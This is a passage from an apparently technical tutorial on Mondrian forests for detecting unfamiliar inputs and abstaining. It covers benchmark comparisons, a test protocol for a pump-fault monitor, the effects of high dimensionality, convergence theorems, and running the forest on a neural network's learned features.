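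| Training samples | Forest | Confidence when wrong | Confidence when right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Mondrian | 0.415 | 0.843 | 0.428 |
| 250 | Online random | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.064 |
| 16,000 | Mondrian | 0.529 | 0.874 | 0.345 |
| 16,000 | Online random | 0.583 | 0.868 | 0.285 |

With 250 samples, the online random forest was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so a threshold on its confidence would have helped little. The Mondrian forest did much better, but most of its advantage was gone with 16,000 samples. A team with plenty of labelled data should expect a smaller benefit than the first two rows suggest.

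The researchers split each of the 18 recordings into a training part and a test part. The test objects therefore came from the same drives as the training objects, so none of these experiments was an out-of-distribution test.

Narr and colleagues came closer to an OOD test in an experiment with 64-feature images of handwritten digits. They first trained a Mondrian forest on the digits 0 to 3 and tested it on all ten, so 332 of the 557 test images showed digits that were missing from the training data. The forest could not label those images correctly, so its accuracy could be at most 40.4%. It reached 39.2%, so it must have labelled about 97% of the familiar digits correctly. Comparing its confidence on familiar and unfamiliar digits would have been a proper OOD test, but the paper reports only the accuracy.

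The study also changed when a node pauses. Accuracy suffered when many samples of one class arrived in a row, because a paused node in the researchers' version kept only its data box and lost the individual samples. They therefore let a node pause only if it held fewer samples than a set limit. Lower limits gave better accuracy on the digits but deeper trees, so they chose 20 as a compromise. This limit should also help with gaps inside a class, such as the one between the two-speed motor's normal speeds, but nobody has measured how much it improves detection.

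A final experiment used a procedure that resembles abstention. After every 1,000 objects, the program requested labels from a person for the most uncertain 5%, 10% or 20% and trained on them. The Mondrian forest reached a higher accuracy than the online random forest, but it also learned better from the same stream when it received every label, so how it selected objects may not have been the main reason.

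### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show how boosted trees, ensembles of neural networks, Gaussian processes and several distance measures behave as alternatives, and how much the result depends on the design of the test.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* tested ensembles of boosted trees and of small neural networks on 23 datasets whose classes have a natural order, such as wine quality. For out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, the researchers replaced the wines or patients with rows from a dataset about songs. Scores based on entropy detected these rows better than scores based on variance. But for finding labelling errors, the best overall score was based on variance and took the order of the classes into account. Replacing a wine's chemistry with audio measurements is a much cruder change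 than most real faults, so the OOD results probably overstate how well every method works.

In the same study, the value of abstention varied widely between datasets. The study measured it with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the most uncertain predictions are exactly the wrong ones and 0 if the order is random. With ordinary label entropy from boosted trees, the ratio was 0.91 on a dataset about balance scales, 0.38 on white wine, 0.15 on a set of job-applicant ratings and slightly negative on a small chemical dataset.

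Besides the very distant points described earlier, Grefsrud and colleagues tested points 80 to 120 units from the centre of the data. The uncertainty of an ensemble of neural networks was close to zero there too, regardless of how much training data it had, while the Gaussian process was again more uncertain. In another experiment, they gave both classes the same distribution, so the features could not help predict the label. The Gaussian process did not show high uncertainty far from the data in this case; only a model that estimates the density of each class did. Early separation should avoid this problem because it doesn't use the labels.

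Two recent methods use other kinds of trees. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) describes a neural network that learns to generate decision trees. The researchers trained it only on normal data, and single trees from it detected out-of-distribution samples better than seven other methods, often by a significant margin. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) tests a set of samples together by measuring how often they reach different leaves in each tree. Readings from a broken thermometer would mostly land in the same few leaves, so the batch would look unusually alike. This method could detect a persistent fault, but it can't be used to decide whether to abstain on a single reading.

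In the most useful comparison for a deployed classifier, Wu, Hao and colleagues (November 2026), in *CCD*, tested 17 detectors, none of them a Mondrian forest, on 14 tables of data. The main classifier was TabPFN, a neural network that predicts labels for new rows by reading a set of labelled examples, with no further training. For each table, the researchers removed one class from the examples and tested whether the detectors flagged rows from that class.

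All the test rows also came from entities, such as people, courses or time periods, that were missing from the examples. A detector had to flag the unknown class without flagging known classes from a new entity. Similarly, a pump monitor should flag a new kind of fault but not a healthy pump that was missing from its data.

| Detector | AUROC, ordinary rows from a random split | AUROC, ordinary rows from new entities | Lowest AUROC on any table, new entities |
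|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN's confidence | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.131 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.786 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.738 | 0.712 | 0.465 |
| Isolation forest | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.414 |
| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.488 |

A random split puts rows from the same entities in both the training and test sets, which makes ordinary test rows look more familiar than they would in use. Every detector in the table did worse on new entities. CCD, the researchers' own method, did best. It combines three distances with the classifier's confidence, after checking how each one responds when known entities are left out of the training examples. When thresholds were low enough to detect 95% of the unknown class, the average false alarm rate was about 50% for CCD, 59% for nearest-neighbour distance and 65% for the isolation forest.

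The classifier's confidence sometimes ranked inputs in the wrong order. On a dataset of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar entities, 0.76 for the unknown class, and 0.51 for known classes from new entities. The unknown class therefore looked safer than known classes from new entities.

A Mondrian forest's early separation probably has a similar weakness, since it also measures unfamiliarity. In the earlier example with ten temperature readings, suppose a worn bearing at a new, hotter site runs at 95 °C. Its early separation by time 1 is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. A pump with a blocked inlet might have a bearing at 49 °C, with an early separation of only 0.3%. A threshold low enough to flag the blocked inlet would also flag the worn bearing, which the classifier could have labelled correctly.

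### A test protocol

Without a published benchmark, a team has to test the forest on its own data. Suppose the pump team now has a year of readings from 24 pumps at four sites, and some of the readings have a third label, "blocked inlet". The team can run three tests, each holding out a different part of the data.

| Held out from training | Readings that should pass | Readings that should raise a flag |
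|---|---|---|
| The class "blocked inlet" | Healthy and worn readings from new pumps | Blocked-inlet readings from new pumps |
| One site | Readings the classifier labels correctly | Readings the classifier mislabels |
| The last three months | Readings the classifier labels correctly | Readings the classifier mislabels |

The first test measures out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In the site and time-period tests, the classifier may still work well despite the change, so these tests measure whether the flag prevents errors. The team should also record the share of readings flagged in both. If the classifier is as accurate at the new site as at the old ones but the monitor flags 40% of the readings there, the monitor isn't ready for that site.

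The procedure is the same for all three tests:

1. Divide the data by pump before doing anything else. In the class test, all the readings from one pump should go into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring readings from one pump are often nearly identical, so a random split would put close copies of the test data into the training data. Scillitoe and colleagues left out whole flows for the same reason. In the time test, the same pumps may appear in both sets, but every training reading must be older than every test reading.
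2. Train the classifier and all the detectors on the same readings, with the same scaling. Besides the Mondrian forest's early separation, include an isolation forest, the classifier's own confidence, and the average distance to the 10 nearest training readings, which is the nearest-neighbour score that Wu and colleagues used.
3. Choose the settings, such as the time for early separation, using only ordinary readings from pumps set aside for this purpose. If the team tries several times and keeps the one that best detects blocked inlets, the result will be too optimistic about faults that nobody has seen yet.
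4. Use those same ordinary readings to set each detector's threshold at the same false alarm rate, perhaps 2%, and then leave it alone. In particular, don't rank the scores within each test batch. If a detector always flags the top 2% of a batch, it will flag 2% even when every reading in the batch is faulty. Wu and colleagues found that ranking within batches also hid most of the detectors' sensitivity to new entities.
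5. Record the AUROC, the detection rate, the actual false alarm rate on the test pumps, the share of readings answered and the error rate among the answers.
6. Repeat the tests with each site held out in turn and with several random seeds. Report the worst result as well as the average, since a detector with a good average can be worse than chance on one dataset.

The precision of a measured detection rate depends more on the number of pumps than on the number of readings. Suppose the test set has 200 blocked-inlet readings from four pumps, and the monitor detects every reading from three of the pumps and none from the fourth. The detection rate is 75%. If the readings were independent, its standard error would be about 3 percentage points. With four independent pumps, it is more than 20 points, which is too large to show which of two similar detectors is better.

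The team can also create artificial faults by altering ordinary test readings. They can set the temperature to −50 °C to simulate a broken cable, hold it at 55 °C for a stuck sensor, or add five degrees for a badly calibrated one. These faults take almost no work to produce and show which failures the monitor can't detect. They shouldn't replace the held-out class, because a broken cable is far easier to detect than most new kinds of wear.

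Nearest-neighbour distance is the main baseline. It outperformed the isolation forest on average in the tests by Wu and colleagues, it has no random variation, and searching 2,000 stored readings takes very little time. If it detects as many faults as the Mondrian forest at the same false alarm rate, the team should prefer it unless the forest also supplies the label or the training set is too large to search quickly. If none of the detectors can find the blocked inlets, the features probably lack the necessary information, and a pressure sensor would help more than another algorithm.

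## Why high-dimensional inputs weaken the signal

The pump examples so far have used two or three sensors. A large turbine can have hundreds, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. With that many features, a fault in one of them hardly changes a Mondrian forest's output, and ordinary inputs start to branch off too. We can calculate both effects from the sizes of the data boxes, without running an experiment.

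### One bad feature among many

Suppose D features each run from 0 to 1 and the training data fill every range, so the root's data box has L = D. An input lies δ beyond the box in each of k features and inside it in all the others, so η = kδ. Its average separation probability at the root, η/(L + η), is then:

kδ / (D + kδ)

| Features (D) | One feature out by 1 | A tenth of the features out by 1 | Every feature out by 1 |
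|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | n/a | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 784 | 0.13% | 9% | 50% |

On the two-sensor pump, the broken thermometer's reading of −50 °C separated at the root with an average probability of 47%. If the pump had 98 more sensors, all reading normally, that probability would fall to 1.8/101.8, or 1.8%. The thermometer would have to read about 4,500 degrees below the coldest training reading to bring it back to 47%. The effect on the label is even smaller, since a weight of 1.8% on a branch that gives each class 50% lowers a prediction of "healthy" only from 100% to 99.1%.

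When every feature shifts by the same amount, D cancels and the probability is δ/(1 + δ). A fault in a shared power supply that shifts all the sensor readings equally is therefore as easy to detect with 784 features as with two.

Images have a further problem, because brightness has fixed limits. If some training images are black at a pixel and others are white there, no new image can lie outside the root's box at that pixel. New images can lie outside the box at pixels that hardly vary in training, such as those in a border that is always black. Such a pixel adds little or nothing to L, but any change beyond its training range adds to η, so the forest is most sensitive there. This works only if the engineer scales pixels by their physical limits, because scaling a constant pixel by its training range would divide by zero.

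Isolation forests also become less sensitive to a single faulty feature as the number of features, D, grows. In an isolation tree grown with the faulty input included, the first cut isolates that input with probability (1/D) × δ/(1 + δ), where δ is how far the feature lies outside the range of the training data. This probability is always below 1/D. With 784 features and δ = 1, it is 0.06%, half the probability for a Mondrian tree.

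### Ordinary inputs branch off too

Take n training values of one continuous feature and one new ordinary value. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest, so the new one falls within the range of the others with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With D independent features, an ordinary input lies inside the whole box with probability:

((n − 1)/(n + 1))^D

| Training points at the node (n) | D = 2 | D = 10 | D = 784 |
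|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 99.99% | 99.97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 98% | 21% |
| 100 | 96% | 82% | under 0.0001% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | practically 0% |

With 60,000 training points, the root's box encloses nearly all ordinary new inputs, even when there are 784 features. With only 2,000 points, it would enclose 46% of them. The rest would lie outside it in at least one feature, but most by very little, so an alarm has to depend on the size of η and not just on whether it is zero.

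Nodes near the leaves hold few points, as in the bottom row, where an ordinary input lies outside the box around ten training points in about 143 of the 784 features. If each feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the input falls outside the box by an average of only 1/12 in each of those 143 features, but these distances add up to η = 11.9. A sensor that fails by its whole range adds about 1 to η.

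The next table compares an ordinary input with the same input after one feature has moved 1 beyond its range. It assumes 784 independent, evenly spread features. For such features, an ordinary input separates at a node of m training points with an average probability of 2/(m(m + 1)), however many there are.

| Training points at the node | η of the ordinary input | Separation, ordinary input | Separation, one feature out by 1 |
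|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | practically 0 | practically 0% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0002% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 131 | 33.3% | 33.5% |

The fault is visible only at the large nodes. An input passes through roughly 15 nodes as the number of training points per node falls from 60,000 to about 40. At each of these nodes, the input has a 0.13% chance of separating because of the fault, or about 2% in total. At smaller nodes, an ordinary input is already further outside the boxes than the fault alone would put it.

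The cutoff for counting a separation as early must therefore be much lower. With L = 784, the first cut comes at time 1/784 on average, and practically every input has separated by time 1, the cutoff that suited the single temperature sensor. By time 0.005, the probability of having separated is about 0.5% for the faulty input and about 0.005% for an ordinary one. Because the program calculates exact weights, it can distinguish these probabilities, so a very low threshold could still catch the fault on data this well behaved.

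η adds up how far an input lies outside the box in each feature. When features are scaled to a range of 1, a drift of 0.01 beyond the range in each of 100 features therefore counts as much as one failed sensor whose reading is a full range outside. A feature with rare, large spikes can also put an ordinary input far outside the box, and with hundreds of such features, one of them will often spike.

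### The link to distance

Two points are close, as far as a Mondrian process is concerned, if they tend to stay in the same cell for a long time. Balog, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016) prove in *The Mondrian Kernel* that the probability of their still being together at time λ is:

exp(−λ × L1 distance)

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two points over all features. The proof uses the smallest box that contains both points. Its linear dimension equals their L1 distance, and any cut through it separates them. By self-consistency, the time until the first such cut is exponentially distributed, with that distance as its rate, wherever the box sits in the larger space.

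This function of distance is the Laplace kernel (a kernel measures how similar two points are). The fraction of trees in a forest that put two points in the same cell approximates this kernel. Balog and colleagues prove that, over a bounded region, the chance of the approximation error exceeding any given size falls exponentially as trees are added.

The sum of the kernel's values between a new input and all the training points is the average number of training points that still share the input's cell at time λ. This score differs from early separation, but it also falls with distance. For 2,000 stored readings, an engineer can calculate it without growing any trees, which gives another baseline with no random variation.

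The trouble in high dimensions is that the distances become nearly equal. For independent features spread evenly from 0 to 1, the distance between two random points has a mean of D/3 and a standard deviation of √(D/18):

| Features | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Mean distance if one feature of the input is 1 beyond its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
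| 784 | 261 | 6.6 | 262.5 |

The fault nearly triples the mean distance when there are two features but adds less than half a percent when there are 784, which is small compared with the ordinary variation.

No choice of lifetime solves this problem. Among 60,000 training points with 784 features, the nearest to a typical new input is about 235 away and the farthest about 288. With a lifetime of 1/261, the input shares a cell with the nearest point in 41% of trees and with the farthest in 33%, so the forest hardly distinguishes them. A longer lifetime increases the ratio between these two probabilities but also makes both very small. At a lifetime of 0.1, the input shares a cell with its nearest neighbour in fewer than one tree in a billion.

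The signal weakens less when features are correlated. Suppose ten thermometers on one bearing always agree in the training data, which run from 40 to 90 °C. One then sticks at 80 °C while the others correctly read 50 °C. Every value is within its range, so η = 0 at the root. Suppose the first cut is at 65 °C on a working thermometer. That cut halves the box along all ten features because the training readings all agree, so L drops from 10 to 5. (With ten independent features, it would drop only to 9.5.) The stuck thermometer now lies 0.30 outside the box, and the reading's average separation probability is 6%. Once the box has shrunk to between 47.5 and 52.5 °C, the probability is 35%. An ordinary reading, with all ten thermometers at 50 °C, lies inside both boxes.

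The number of features is a crude guide to how much the signal will weaken. Vu and Watson (2026) note in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* that high-dimensional data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. For example, neighbouring pixels in an image repeat much of the same information.

### What the theorems guarantee

Mondrian forests have better mathematical guarantees than most other forests, but those guarantees don't cover unfamiliar inputs.

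Mourtada, Gaïffas and Scornet (2018) prove the central results in *Minimax optimal rates for Mondrian trees and forests*, for a Mondrian process with lifetime λ on a cube with sides of length 1. Along each feature, the cell around any point extends in each direction by an exponentially distributed distance with mean 1/λ, or to the edge of the cube if that is closer. A typical cell is therefore about 2/λ wide, and the expected number of cells, as noted earlier, is (1 + λ)^D.

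These two facts limit the forest's error. Suppose the function to be learned is Lipschitz, which means that its value changes by at most c per unit of distance. The mean squared error is then at most:

4Dc²/λ² + (1 + λ)^D × (2σ² + 9B²)/n

Here σ² bounds the noise variance and B is the function's largest absolute value. The first term bounds the error from the function's variation within a cell, which shrinks as the lifetime grows. The second bounds the error from having too few training points in each cell, which grows with the lifetime. A lifetime of order n^(1/(D+2)) best balances the two terms and gives an error of order n^(−2/(D+2)). This is the minimax rate, so no method can have a faster rate for all Lipschitz functions.

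Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^((D+2)/2) times as much data. If the function is smoother, so that its slope is also Lipschitz, a large enough forest has the faster rate n^(−4/(D+4)) away from the edges of the cube:

| Features | Extra data to halve the error, Lipschitz function | Extra data to halve the error, smoother function |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 11 times |
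| 784 | about 10^118 times | about 10^59 times |

Mourtada and colleagues describe the rate as very slow when there are many features, and note that the same problem affects every method that makes so few assumptions about the function. The faster rate also requires training data whose density is positive everywhere and doesn't change too abruptly. A single tree can't achieve this rate because it lacks the averaging that smooths out the steps between cells in a forest. The forest's guarantee is weaker near the edges of the input space.

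If the probability of each class is a Lipschitz function of the features, a two-class classifier's extra error compared with the best possible classifier shrinks faster than n^(−1/(D+2)).

All of these errors are averages over new inputs from the training distribution. A reading of −50 °C never occurs in that distribution, so the forest could predict anything for it and the theorem would still hold. The forest in the theorem also lacks the mechanism that a flag needs, because inputs don't branch off from its trees. It cuts the whole cube, predicts the average label in the input's cell, and returns zero if the cell is empty.

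Bettinger, Portier and Saumard (2026) show in *Pointwise convergence of purely random partition estimators* that a Mondrian tree achieves the minimax rate at any fixed point of the cube, provided the density of the training data stays above some positive constant throughout the cube. Two simpler kinds of random tree do not achieve this rate, because they choose each cut's feature with equal probability and so produce some long, thin cells. Bettinger, Portier and Saumard (2025) had already proved in *On the pointwise and sup-norm errors for local regression estimators* that roughly equal-sided cells are necessary for the best rate and, apart from logarithmic factors, sufficient.

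A Mondrian tree cuts longer sides more often, which keeps its cells from becoming long and thin. This property gives the optimal rate, but it also contributes to the dilution of the signal, because the first cut may fall on any of the normal features instead of the faulty one.

### Confidence intervals

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Underwood (2025) derive confidence intervals for a forest's predictions in *Inference with Mondrian Random Forests*. If the label is 1 for "worn" and 0 for "healthy", a 95% interval at 61 °C and 3.8 mm/s is meant to contain the true share of worn bearings at those readings. The interval is not a test of whether a reading belongs to the training distribution.

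The method requires the input to be a fixed point in the interior of the data's support (the region where training inputs can occur), with positive density around it. The function, the density and the noise must be reasonably smooth. The lifetime λ must grow with the amount of data n, but slowly enough that n/λ^D, which acts as the effective sample size, also keeps growing. The forest also needs at least about (log n)^D trees, because some trees put the input in an unusually small cell and only a large forest averages this out.

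With the pump's 2,000 readings, the conditions quickly become demanding as sensors are added. At a lifetime of 5, n/λ^D falls from 80 with two sensors to 0.0002 with ten. If we ignore constant factors, (log n)^D rises from 58 trees to about 640 million. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest about √n trees in practice, or 45 here, so the larger figure isn't a literal requirement, but it does show that the theory is a poor guide with ten sensors and so little data.

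The interval widens where training data are sparse, because its variance is inversely proportional to the density. But if a new input lies in a part of the cube with no training data, its cell can be empty in every tree. The method defines zero divided by zero as zero, so the prediction and the estimated variance are then both 0, and the interval has no width. For the pump, that would be a prediction of "healthy" with apparently perfect precision. Anyone who uses these intervals should check separately that the input's cells contain training points.

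The simplest version of the interval needs a longer lifetime than the one that predicts best, so that the forest's bias is small compared with its random error. Cattaneo and colleagues also combine forests with different lifetimes so that their largest biases cancel. This corrected version achieves the minimax rate for smoother functions too, but its guarantee still covers only points inside the support.

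### Accuracy with many features

The rates are worst cases, and in practice a Mondrian forest can classify well with hundreds of features. In the 2014 tests, it nearly matched ordinary random forests on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits with 256 features, 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which probably helped.

The Mondrian forest did worse on the DNA sequences, which had 180 features, three classes and only 1,400 training examples. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues retrained it on just the 60 most relevant features, its accuracy improved significantly. The same happened with a version of extremely randomized trees that also ignores the labels.

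A balanced tree for 1,400 examples makes roughly 10 or 11 cuts on the way to a leaf. If all 180 features have equal ranges, only about three or four of those cuts fall on the 60 relevant ones. The rest divide the training data into smaller groups without making the labels in each group any more alike.

These tests did not assess uncertainty, so the good result on USPS is not evidence that the forest would detect a letter or a smudged scan among the digits. The calculations above give reason to doubt that it would. A forest can label digits well as long as similar images tend to end up together, even if familiar and unfamiliar images all branch off just above a leaf, which makes them hard to tell apart.

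Removing 120 irrelevant features from a set of 180 raises the root separation probability from 0.6% to 1.6% for an input with one relevant feature 1 outside its training range. But the monitor can no longer detect faults in the removed features.

### Giving features different weights

An engineer can shrink a feature's range instead of removing the feature, so that the Mondrian process cuts it less often. Balog's 2015 report treated the single lifetime as a limitation and proposed a "Mondrian grid", which gives each feature its own lifetime.

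O'Reilly (2024) analyses forests with weighted features in *Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests*. Suppose only s of the D features affect the function. If the weights of the others approach zero fast enough as the data grow, the error rate depends on s instead of D. With two relevant features among ten, halving the squared error of a Lipschitz function would then take 4 times as much data instead of 64 times.

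The feature weights have to become very small. Suppose a forest with a lifetime of 10 uses 100 features, and the engineer shrinks 98 of them to a hundredth of their original range. Each of the 98 multiplies the expected number of cells by only 1.1, but together they multiply it by about 11,000.

O'Reilly proves that if the function is linear and every feature affects it, no choice of weights lets a Mondrian tree improve on the slow rate for D features. For example, if wear depended only on the sum of ten sensor readings, it would vary along only one direction, but a tree that cuts one sensor at a time would have to cut all ten to approximate it.

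### Oblique cuts

An oblique cut depends on a combination of features, such as whether the ten readings add up to more than 4. The program can make such cuts by multiplying each input by a matrix and then growing an ordinary Mondrian tree on the results.

Oblique cuts improve the rate only if their directions match the function. O'Reilly and Tran (2021) prove in *Minimax Rates for High-Dimensional Random Tessellation Forests* that forests with a wide choice of directions also have the minimax rate, but this is still the slow rate for D features. O'Reilly shows that if the function depends on only s combinations of the features, a forest that cuts along those combinations has the rate for s dimensions. Estimated directions give the same rate if their error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(s+2)). If the error shrinks towards zero more slowly, the rate lies between those for s and D dimensions.

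Baptista, O'Reilly and Xie (2024) give a way to learn the directions in *TrIM*, short for "transformed iterative Mondrian" forests. The program does the following:

1. Grow an ordinary Mondrian forest.
2. For each training point, move one feature slightly up and slightly down and record how much the prediction changes. Doing this for every feature gives an estimate of the function's slope at that point.
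3. Multiply the slope in each feature by the slope in every other feature, and average these products over all the points. The result is a D × D matrix that is large in directions where the prediction changes a lot.
4. Rescale the matrix, multiply the training inputs by it, and grow a new forest.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new forest, if desired.

A simpler version learns one weight for each feature. In experiments on simulated and real data, the method improved the accuracy of Mondrian forests for regression, and repeating the steps helped further.

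The theoretical gain is modest because the first forest has to learn the slopes in all D dimensions. For a smooth function that depends on two directions among ten features, the guarantee implies that halving the squared error takes between 17 and 64 times as much data, depending on the probability with which the guarantee must hold. The guarantee also requires separate data for learning the matrix and for growing the new forest, and it covers only one round, although Baptista and colleagues recommend several in practice.

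### What this means for a monitor

None of these papers tests whether weights or oblique cuts help to detect unfamiliar inputs. Learning them from the labels could make a monitor worse. Suppose only two of 100 sensors help to predict wear, and the engineer multiplies the other 98 by 0.01, which reduces L from 100 to 2.98. The root separation probability for a fault of size 1 then rises from 1% to 25% in a relevant sensor, but falls from 1% to 0.3% in one of the others. These weights suit a forest that supplies the label itself, since a fault in an irrelevant sensor does little harm to its predictions. A forest that monitors a separate classifier needs weights that reflect which inputs that classifier relies on and which sensors are likely to fail.

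Splitting the features into groups avoids choosing weights. If the engineer gives each group of ten sensors its own forest, a sensor that is out of range by 1 has a root separation probability of 9%, compared with 1% in a single forest for all 100. Ten forests produce ten scores, so each score needs a lower false alarm rate, perhaps 0.2% to keep the total at or below 2%. Sensors that normally move together belong in the same group, because separate forests can't detect when those sensors stop moving together.

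O'Reilly notes that the combinations of features can also come from domain knowledge. Suppose the difference between two of the ten thermometers ranged from −1 to 1 °C in training. After scaling, a difference of 30 °C lies 14.5 beyond that range. If the engineer adds this difference to the ten temperatures as an eleventh feature, L = 11 and the reading separates at the root with an average probability of 57%, even though each thermometer's value is within its normal range. When nobody knows which combinations matter, a neural network can learn a smaller set of features from the raw inputs.

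## Running the forest on a neural network's learned features

A neural network that labels photographs first turns each photograph's pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called learned features. ResNet-18, a small image network, produces 512 features, and its last layer computes the class scores from them. A Mondrian forest can run on these features instead of on the pixels. The method is the same for text and audio, except that the engineer usually averages the features over all the words or time steps so that every input yields a list of the same length.

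Suppose the pump team installs a camera that photographs each bearing, and a ResNet-18 labels the photographs "healthy" or "worn". The team can add a forest as a monitor as follows:

1. Leave the network as it is, run the training photographs through it and save the output of one inner layer for each.
2. Divide each list of features by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared features.
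3. If there are hundreds of features, reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of features that vary most across the training data.
4. Scale the results and grow the forest without pausing.
5. Put every new photograph through the same steps, with the same constants, and compute its early separation.

A network usually fits its training photographs more closely than new ones, so ordinary new photographs can look slightly unfamiliar to the forest. The team should therefore use photographs that neither the network nor the forest has trained on to choose the time before which a separation counts as early.

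### Layer, normalization and number of components

The last hidden layer is the usual choice, but it isn't the best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which don't. For the camera, an unknown make of bearing would be near-OOD and a photograph of the floor would be far-OOD. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) added features from earlier layers of a ResNet-18 to those from its last hidden layer in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, adding three earlier layers raised the AUROC for far-OOD images from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered it for near-OOD images from 0.796 to 0.771. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, which near-OOD images share with the training data.

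An early layer produces a grid of values for each feature, one for every position in the image. The researchers kept only each grid's smallest value, largest value and share of positive values, so that an object's position in the image matters less.

Dividing by length (step 2) matters because many networks replace negative values with zero, which leaves most features with a training minimum near zero. If someone leaves the lens cap on, the black image may produce weak features, all close to zero. These lie inside the root's data box, so η = 0. After the division, only the proportions between the features count, and the black image may stand out. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found a similar weakness in the Mahalanobis distance. With one vision transformer, it missed at least 10% of the images in 14 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images. After normalization, there were no such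 failures. However, Yahiaoui and colleagues note that normalization makes the features less sensitive to changes that mainly affect their size.

The number of components is harder to choose. An input that lies outside the box by 1 in a single feature separates at the root with an average probability of 0.2% when there are 512 features, and 4.8% when there are 20 components. But PCA keeps the directions in which ordinary photographs vary, and an unfamiliar object may differ in a direction that PCA discards.

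Scaling matters here too. Suppose ordinary photographs span 10 units along one component and 0.5 along another, and a new photograph lies 1 unit beyond the range of the narrow one. Without scaling, its root separation probability is 1/11.5, or 9%. Scaling both components to run from 0 to 1 puts the photograph 2 units outside a box with L = 2, which raises the probability to 50%. But scaling also amplifies noise in the narrow components, so very narrow ones are better left out.

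*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) reports that reducing the features did not improve a Mahalanobis detector on lung scans. Mahalanobis distance already accounts for correlated features, so a Mondrian forest may benefit more from the reduction. It makes sense to compare 10, 20 and 50 components on one held-out class and keep a different class for the final test.

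### Object recognition for robots

The closest published work comes from robotics, where new objects keep appearing and labelled examples are scarce. Ullrich (2016), in *Combined Deep and Active Learning for Online 3D Object Recognition*, used the University of Washington's RGB-D Object dataset, which has colour and depth images of 300 household objects. Ullrich fine-tuned a network by continuing its training on the colour images, then extracted features, added others from the depth images and reduced their number. A support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between classes, beat the best published accuracy using these features.

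In *Selecting CNN features for online learning of 3D objects*, Ullrich, Ali and colleagues (2017) improved the combination further with an algorithm that selects the most useful features. They again claim the record accuracy for the SVM, this time a linear one. For the Mondrian forest they report a strong result in active learning, in which the program asks a person to label only selected objects. The forest was evidently attractive because it could keep learning from a stream. These results measure accuracy and labelling effort, so they don't show whether the forest would flag an object from an unknown class. The low overconfidence that Narr and colleagues measured on KITTI doesn't show this either, since their forest used 60 hand-designed features.

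A later system from the same group abandoned Mondrian trees. Denninger and Triebel, in *Persistent Anytime Learning of Objects from Unseen Classes*, call these trees "not suited for high dimensional feature spaces", though they didn't test them. Their forest runs on features from ResNet-50, a larger network, and uses the labels to choose its cuts. Each update trains new trees on a sample of the data and replaces the least accurate old ones, without modifying the others. The program can stop after any tree and still have a working forest, which is why they call the method "anytime" learning.

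Each node stores only a feature and a cut point, which together take 12 bytes. It has no data box, so no input can branch off and a photograph of an unknown object ends up in a leaf like any other photograph. The "unseen classes" in the title are classes that a person labels later.

The forest began with 270 of the 300 objects, and the other 30 appeared during training. Its final accuracy on all 300 was 84.7% when the program discarded old data, 90.2% when it kept a pool of 30,000 examples, and 91.0% when it kept everything. An ordinary random forest that trained on all the data at once reached 93.0%.

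In 2025, Triebel and others returned to the problem with a method that doesn't use a forest. *CLEVER* (Lee, Birr and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system that asks a person for help when it is uncertain about an object. The system takes features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and gives each class its own small Bayesian neural network, which averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights.

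### Feature collapse

All these systems rely on unfamiliar objects producing unfamiliar features, but an unfamiliar object may produce familiar ones. Suppose a network for the two-sensor pump computes a single feature, scaled temperature plus scaled vibration minus 0.5, and replaces negative results with zero. In the worked example, this feature is 0 for both healthy bearings and positive for all three worn ones, so it classifies all five readings correctly.

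The broken thermometer's reading of −50 °C and 2 mm/s gives −2.18, which the network also turns into 0. A forest grown on the sensor readings gave this input a roughly even chance of separating at the root. In a forest grown on the learned feature, the input has the same value as the healthy bearings, so η = 0 at every node. No other score computed from that feature could distinguish them either.

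*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this failure, called feature collapse, in networks whose last layer is a Gaussian process. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features, the Gaussian process gives confident predictions for both. This can happen even in a network with high accuracy. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), networks performed equally well on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, so it was impossible to tell from test accuracy which of them had collapsed features.

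Ordinary training encourages this, because a classifier can ignore any difference that doesn't affect the label. Late in training, the features of each class often shrink towards the class average, which is called neural collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the two phenomena and uses neural collapse to assess how far a network's features have collapsed, without retraining it. Researchers first saw neural collapse in the last hidden layer and have since found it in earlier layers.

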